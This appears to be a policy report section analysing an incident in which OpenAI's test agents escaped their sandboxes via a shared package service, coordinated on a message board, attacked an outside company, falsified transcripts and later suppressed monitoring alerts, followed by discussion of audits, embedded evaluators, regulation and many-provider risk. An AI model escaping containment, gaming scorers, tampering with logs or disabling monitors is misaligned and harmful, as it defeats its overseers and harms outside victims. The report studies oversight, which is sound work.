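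Training had made the problem worse. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that agents had increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment. Some had completed tasks that way and been rewarded, which encouraged more probing. The test also contributed, because 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

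The sandbox and network limits failed in a correlated way because they shared a weakness. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but agents in separate sandboxes could all reach the same internal service, which supplied them with software packages. Once they could misuse that service, they could get round both their isolation from one another and their isolation from the internet.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring was also limited, mostly covering the coding agents its own staff used and research tests much less. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This gap is harder to excuse than the missing classifiers, because a monitor that only observes doesn't change what an agent can do. OpenAI could have used one without distorting the measurement.

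OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack out-of-scope systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging for customers, but a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board that the others joined, so instructions alone would be a poor substitute for a sandbox that agents can't escape.

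### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's investigation. The third account is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research staff | California |
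|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff and outside advisers | Six days on OpenAI's premises, the messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Public information and a limited response to subpoenas |
| Explanation | A rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | Agents cooperating to fool the test's automated scorer | A culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety |
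| Main limitation | The company is judging itself | Earlier training incidents and OpenAI's fixes were out of scope | Allegations that no court has tested |

OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed their motive for attacking.

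METR and OpenAI also give different accounts of how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to tamper with records of the agents' actions changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements may concern different records. Anyone who relies on transcripts to judge a model's behaviour needs to know which ones agents can alter.

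METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". The report is still the best independent evidence of what the agents did, but its exact counts deserve some caution.

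### California's lawsuit

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's report calls the attack an outlier and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

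OpenAI's chronology supports much of the state's argument. When tests resumed on 7 July, staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and a team had seen agents on the internet in May, so another escape was foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone should have predicted that hundreds of agents would jointly attack an outside company. The complaint's objection to removing protections during tests is weaker on its own, because a developer can't measure dangerous abilities with every safeguard switched on, but it is stronger when the developer puts too little in their place.

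The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. A company that searches harder will find more cases, so a high count doesn't prove that its safeguards are worse than a competitor's.

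Other cases in the complaint appear more serious. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The dates and severity of the 80 cases would be far more useful for judging OpenAI's precautions than their number. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it such details and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

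California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The unfair competition claim rests partly on the state's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. On the nuisance claim, the state asks the court to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value, much as courts weigh risk against burden under the reasonable-care standard. The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total only $400,000, but it could instead count, for instance, the number of people misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. Even so, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

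OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his 22 November newsletter, but Reuters' report on it, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, mentions no further filing.

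### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa* reports that Anthropic revealed in July that its Claude models had broken into the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. One model published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. According to NPR, Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

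These cases make it less likely that the July attack resulted purely from one company's culture. Several developers test their models' hacking ability with safeguards reduced, and they may rely on similar protections when they do. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress that many frontier companies depend mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Where developers also use the same outside firm to run their tests, one mistake by that firm could affect all of them. This does not settle whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests in June, because a company can have reason to act on a risk that its whole industry shares.

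### Warning signs of insufficient precautions

An outsider can seldom inspect a sandbox, but can ask which models the safeguards cover. A list of classifiers and account checks may describe only the public product, and the model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly says that OpenAI "released" it. A rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered the model. It is therefore useful to ask which protections apply when a model has the most ability and the fewest safeguards, which is probably during a test.

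Anyone judging a developer's monitoring can also ask what share of all model activity, inside and outside the company, its monitors cover. OpenAI watched its coding agents more closely than its research tests, and Anthropic's filters had missed contractor traffic.

It is a bad sign when the victim discovers an incident before the developer does. A single case could be bad luck, but NPR reports that outside researchers have since found more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. If outsiders keep finding incidents that the developer missed, there are probably others that nobody has found. Anyone judging a developer's safety measures can ask for a list of incidents showing who discovered each one and how long it had been going on.

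How staff respond to their own alerts is just as revealing. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and on 5 July, six days before it. An outsider who saw only the detection rate would have counted both as successes. It is better to ask how many serious alerts led someone to stop the activity, and who had the authority to stop it.

Disclosure is harder to judge. OpenAI went public quickly, a day after discovering its agents' connection to the attack. But the public didn't learn about the events of May and June until August, after the damage. A developer may have good reason to withhold technical details until a supplier has repaired a flaw, but that wouldn't justify withholding the fact that agents had escaped. By the state's count, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its known incidents by November. Anyone who estimates risk from public reports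 alone could therefore be far too optimistic.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it works

OpenAI has removed the shared service from its test environment. Under its August plan, high-risk model code must run in sandboxes that act as separate computers, behind two independent sets of network controls, so that if one set fails, the other should still work. OpenAI also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, most of which had not been monitored this way before. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. The measure that most directly addresses the failure of 27 June is a new procedure, which is to define which behaviours count as incidents, who must respond and who may stop the work.

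OpenAI claims that its new monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the main evidence that the monitoring works, but it is a relatively easy test because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and the people who received the alert in June let the test continue.

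Later events are less encouraging. OpenAI's pause in September followed another incident. According to the Associated Press's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the problem in October, but its claim about July assumes that the monitor stays on.

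METR's August investigation didn't examine the fixes. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators to establish whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes of an incident, including any training that rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A more direct test would be to let outsiders run similarly persistent agents on impossible tasks inside the rebuilt environment, then record whether any escape and how long staff take to stop them.

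## Checking the developer's claims from outside

Outsiders seldom get to run agents inside a developer's own test environment, and usually have much less access. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company has let independent groups examine early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups assessed abilities such as offensive hacking, planning laboratory work and subverting oversight.

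Outside groups that test a model can report what it did under the conditions they tried. They can't tell from such a test whether the developer's filters cover all its traffic, whether staff act on alerts, or what other models the company is running. Checking those things takes an audit of the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three parts of a company together: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes how staff decide on releases and respond to incidents. They include hardware because computing power that a company can't account for may have gone into a model the auditor never heard about. The auditor also judges separately whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice. A developer that says it reviews serious alerts within a week,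 and does so, would pass the first check and probably fail the second.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* falls between testing and auditing. The participating developers shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated at intervals without waiting for a model release. But the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers have to trust that nothing important was left out.

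### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The costs below are their own rough estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume heavy investment in the higher levels.

| Level | Duration | Access | Expected readiness | Rough cost |
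|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Already possible | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, samples of logs, safety cases, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process, decision or safety-related message | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
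| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, do some red-teaming and interview a few key people. They can switch the safety classifiers on and off and read the model's chain of thought. They will find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They take most of what the company tells them on trust, so they could miss an ability that needs skilled prompting, and they would miss anything the company chose to hide. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

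AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they are examining is the one customers get, look for deliberate underperformance, and compare records of past decisions with the written policy. This can expose negligence or reveal that a company published only its favourable results. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

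An AAL-3 auditor is allowed to look at anything and watches decisions about training runs and releases as the company makes them. The certificate lapses when something important changes. An audit at this level should detect most concealment, including a large undisclosed training run, but it could still miss deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the auditor's own monitoring.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several teams that share no dependencies inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering, use logs that reveal any alteration, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision this level being used, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, auditors could miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

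The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not safety, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and would gain from wider auditing. This doesn't discredit the scheme, but it is a good reason for someone else to check the costs and dates.

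### One claim at four levels

A developer's claim that its filters cover all use of a model can be wrong for 11 months without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's contractor traffic showed.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The filters worked on the public interface during the test, and the company states in writing that they cover everything else | Any route the auditor didn't try |
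| AAL-2 | In the routes and months sampled, the filters checked all the traffic, and staff followed the procedure for opening new routes | A route missing from the company's list |
| AAL-3 | The number of conversations the model handled has matched the number the filters checked every day since monitoring began | Falsified counts |
| AAL-4 | The hardware and logs show no copy of the model running outside the filtered system | An unknown method of evasion |

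The auditor has to choose carefully which records to sample. Constantin's report gives a figure of 133 million unfiltered chats, or about 12 million a month if they were spread evenly over the 11 months. Suppose, as an invented total, that the model handled a billion conversations a month, so that 1.2% were unfiltered. If an auditor drew 300 conversations at random from everything the model handled, the chance of including at least one unfiltered conversation would be:

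1 − 0.988³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

If the auditor drew the 300 from the filter's own logs, the chance would be zero, because unfiltered conversations never reach those logs. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore catch this gap with little effort, but only by using a record of usage that doesn't depend on the filter, such as the count kept by the servers that run the model. An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly miss it, because testing the public interface doesn't show what contractors do.

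A finding also goes out of date when the company changes its systems, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

### Dangers that arise before the final model

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) that external evaluators get access too late. It says they have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and gives three reasons why that is too little.

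A dangerous model may do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by running copies of itself inside the company without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alerts, which tests of the model can't reveal. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only until the test is over. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

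Apollo's best example is the Hugging Face attack, since pre-release tests would never have covered the internal prototype behind most of it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never learn of those notes. Training records also matter for interpreting good results. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI risks, who said outsiders need these records to tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

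This is persuasive about what final testing misses. It is less clear whether outsiders on the premises would have prevented the attack, though TecnoAndroid says many researchers believe they would have. OpenAI's own staff found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. An outsider with no deadline to meet might have judged the warning differently, but would have needed a way to stop the test or at least reach someone who could.

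Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than a third party could learn, but argues that recognising scheming takes a different skill from building models, and that one outside group can develop that skill and apply it at several companies. An outsider can also read confidential records and publish only the conclusion. Both advantages depend on routine access, because a group that has seen only one cooperative company, once, has little to compare it with.

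### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work partly inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that these "embedded" assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The details vary considerably between assessors.

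| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Code, data, training records and intermediate versions, for agreed models and periods | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to cut confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
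| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, limited to released models, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

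METR appears to have the most freedom within its subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement, says METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments for the chosen training run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) says the scope of METR's second assessment, which covers the monitors, was still under discussion.

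Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried to do so during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, because almost any embarrassing record from a training run also contains information a competitor would want.

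Stricter terms apply to information from conversations with staff. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for two weeks in May, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. This right is a real protection because readers will draw some conclusion from repeated refusals.

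Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

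The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found the same tendencies that led to the July attack in such a model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI has some reason to protect details of unreleased products, but it could do that with redactions, as it does elsewhere in the agreement.

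### "Employee-like access"

These terms fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, he pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible partners, but thinks they clearly don't meet Altman's commitment.

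Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported more specific objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Von Arx is concerned because outsiders rely on employees to tell them what they have overlooked. The terms make this harder, because assessors have to know roughly what to ask for, and employees who want to volunteer something have to do so with the company's knowledge.

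Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones also objects that the four assessors have very different amounts of time and access. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce themselves published support most of the article's criticism.

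OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. There is some evidence that the terms for assessors are improving. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier trial, from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Staff accompanied both on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. By November, Apollo and Transluce had won the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

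According to CNA, companies also fear that evaluators with full access could take secrets to a competitor. The worry is legitimate, since someone who works at several developers in turn would be well placed to do so. Rules about devices and confidentiality address much of this risk. But the fear of leaks doesn't explain why an assessor who already works on the premises under those rules must tell the company when an employee talks to them.

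Apollo had months of access, internal documents and interviews, so its work looks like AAL-2 for a few claims. A full AAL-2 audit would also look at how the company makes decisions. Transluce's six weeks of work seems closer to AAL-1, though with some unusually good documents. The access Altman promised in September would have been closer to AAL-3, where auditors can interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that AAL-3 was very difficult at best, so Altman may have promised something OpenAI didn't yet know how to deliver, although giving auditors access to Slack needs no new technology.

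It is unclear how far Anthropic has carried out the pledge that prompted Altman's. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access. TecnoAndroid, in its report on the same OpenAI announcement, says the idea came from Anthropic but OpenAI seems to be the first to act on it. Neither outlet gives terms for Anthropic's arrangement comparable to those Apollo and Transluce published. Until someone publishes such terms, outsiders should probably treat Anthropic's commitment as a promise and OpenAI's weaker programme as better documented.

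### Who pays and who chooses

An assessor's independence depends partly on money. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR did its August investigation on similar terms. An unpaid assessor loses no income if the company dislikes its report, but it could still lose access, which may be worth more to a research group than a fee.

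Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps debug a training run shouldn't also tell the public that the run was safe, because it would be judging its own work.

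OpenAI chose all four assessors, and it must approve the individuals whom Transluce sends. The stated grounds for screening are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable, but nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI passed over a more critical group. The programme's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Cooling-off periods limit how quickly people can move between an assessor and a developer, which matters because both recruit from the same few hundred people.

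Brundage and colleagues make the independence rules stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, published terms of engagement and a limit on how much an auditor depends on one client's money. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Transluce will report its working conditions against one such standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

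There may also be too few qualified people. Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months, to examine four claims at one company. Repeating it every year at each of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks would take 288 person-months a year, or 24 full-time people for those four claims alone. Twelve AAL-2 audits would cost perhaps $12 million or slightly more, which developers of this size can easily afford. Experienced investigators are harder to find, and METR's trouble with unreliable AI agents in August suggests that software can only partly replace them.

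### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Auditors rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, so what happens to those employees matters. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The reasons for the dismissals are in dispute. RBC-Ukraine reports that the three were dismissed for passing confidential information to METR's auditors. Boise State Public Radio reports that they said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. In November, Korbak wrote that Altman's phrase about employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

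Both accounts could be true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule and still be right that the company is retreating. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information the evaluators received and whether their agreement covered it. The dismissals would be alarming if the evaluators were entitled to see the information, but OpenAI had a stronger case if it was unrelated to their work.

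Whatever the truth, other employees may conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky, and the November terms do little to reassure them. A developer could fix this by stating in writing that it will not discipline anyone for answering an accredited auditor's questions within the scope of the audit. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who report them to an outside assessor.

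### Lessons from Arthur Andersen

Financial auditors have faced the same conflicts for much longer. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron had hidden large debts, and it collapsed in December 2001. Andersen staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then clients had left and the firm had all but ceased to exist.

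Andersen had built its reputation over almost 90 years, and reputation is the main thing that keeps an unregulated auditor honest. It wasn't enough, probably because the partners who dealt with Enron gained more from keeping the client than they stood to lose personally from a scandal that might never happen.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and it required the lead partner to change every five years and a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the board, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects.

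An AI developer could copy some of this without waiting for a law. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already receives Transluce's full report. The committee could also choose the assessors and settle disputes over access, which would take both decisions away from the managers whose work is under review. A rule like the one on consulting would stop an organisation such as Goodfire from auditing a model it had helped to train.

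Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would be a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The PCAOB's record suggests that we should expect only modest results from such a body. In its 2023 inspections, two decades after it was created, the board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board tends to pick riskier ones. Still, the inspections give the public a figure for how often auditors fall short, and nobody could produce a comparable one for AI assessments.

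Until AI has standards as detailed as those of accounting, an inspector could confirm that an AI auditor was honest and careful but would struggle to show that the auditor's conclusion was wrong.

### Which rules require an audit

Most developers can still decide how much outsiders see. California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

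| Rule | What it does about outside checks | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires audits from 2028 | Developers the law covers |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Rewards voluntary certification with a defence against some lawsuits | No one, since it is optional |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Registers AI auditors and regulates their conduct | Auditors |
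| EU Code of Practice | Requires independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Companies that signed |
| White House Accord | Promises an external auditor | Six companies, voluntarily |

Illinois has gone furthest, and its law's 2028 start gives auditors time to hire and to develop their methods. If the forecasts in the AAL paper are roughly right, AAL-2 audits should be routine by then. The value of any such law depends on how deep the audits go. If a developer can comply by showing a few documents to a firm it picked, outsiders will learn little from the certificate about the developer's filters or internal models.

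California's SB 813 would have had private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify developers' models. A certified developer could then have cited the certificate in its defence if sued over an injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would have had to watch the certifiers closely. The other Californian proposal, AB 1405, would have done part of what the PCAOB does by making AI auditors register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. It would not have created demand for audits by itself, so it would have worked best alongside a law like the one in Illinois.

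Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model that could pose serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A shortage of evaluators can therefore legally excuse a developer from outside testing. The requirement also mostly covers model testing, so a developer could meet it without any outsider checking how staff handle alerts. The AI Act gives the AI Office the stronger power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the regulator rather than the developer chooses the evaluator.

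The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest of these and the weakest in law, because it is a voluntary pledge that no court can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers outside auditors, oversight committees and the companies' internal controls.

The Accord has still had some effect. OpenAI wrote in November that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, where it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI cited the Accord rather than Altman's pledge of 12 September, which promised much more. A company that has made two promises will naturally measure itself against the easier one. Because the Accord isn't binding, OpenAI could let the programme lapse after the pilots without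 breaking any law.

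## Why more providers make the question harder

An outside assessor can examine one developer closely, but someone refused by that developer's model can try another developer's. If the second model is capable enough to help and less well protected, the first developer's safeguards have only delayed them. Protection against a determined attacker therefore depends on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack. Because of this weakest-provider problem, a careful developer can meet its own safety standard while the public remains exposed.

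### The arithmetic of many providers

If each of n providers independently has a 95% chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ.

| Providers with a capable enough model | Chance that all are adequate, at 95% each | Chance each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.8% |

With 30 providers, keeping a 95% chance that none falls short requires each to cut its own chance of falling short from 5% to about 0.17%. Nobody could currently verify that, because the evidence behind even one good safety case is too weak to distinguish 95% from 99.8%.

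Extending the earlier worked example shows how a weak provider affects the number of attacks. In that example, an unguarded model added 0.02 biological attacks a year and the limit was 0.001, so the safeguards had to defeat 95% of attempts. Suppose a second provider offers an equally capable model with safeguards that defeat only half of attempts. All the attackers start with the first provider, and some of those it stops then try the second.

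| Stopped attackers who try the weaker provider | Extra attacks a year if the careful provider stops 95% | Extra attacks a year if it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| 20% | 0.0029 | 0.0022 |
| All | 0.0105 | 0.0101 |

If everyone the careful provider blocks switches to the weaker provider, the risk is about ten times the limit. The careful provider can reduce that risk by only 4% by raising its blocking rate from 95% to 99%. Raising the weaker provider's rate from 50% to 75% would cut the risk by almost half.

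### Where the calculation misleads

Thirty providers matter only if all 30 have a model that can help with the harm in question. Many models can write a convincing scam email, but very few could help design a new pathogen, so the number of relevant providers depends on the threat model. That number also grows as more developers reach a given level of ability.

Providers aren't independent either, because they read the same research and copy one another's methods. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flaw in these common methods leaves every provider inadequate, and that each otherwise has about a 1% chance of falling short on its own. Each provider still has a 95% chance of being adequate, but the chance that all 30 are adequate is 70%, compared with 21% if their failures were independent. Correlation helps here because an attacker needs only one provider to fail, whereas within a single provider's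 safety stack it does harm because the attacker has to beat every layer. But if the common methods do fail, no safe provider is left, and one universal jailbreak might work on all 30.

Providers also serve different people. A company that sells a model to hospitals under contract may never encounter an attacker, and someone refused by one chat service may not try another. The 20% row is probably closer to casual misuse, and the last row to a patient attacker. But anyone who can download and run an open-weight model can use it, so the most important question is how far such models trail the closed ones.

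### How many have caught up, and how fast

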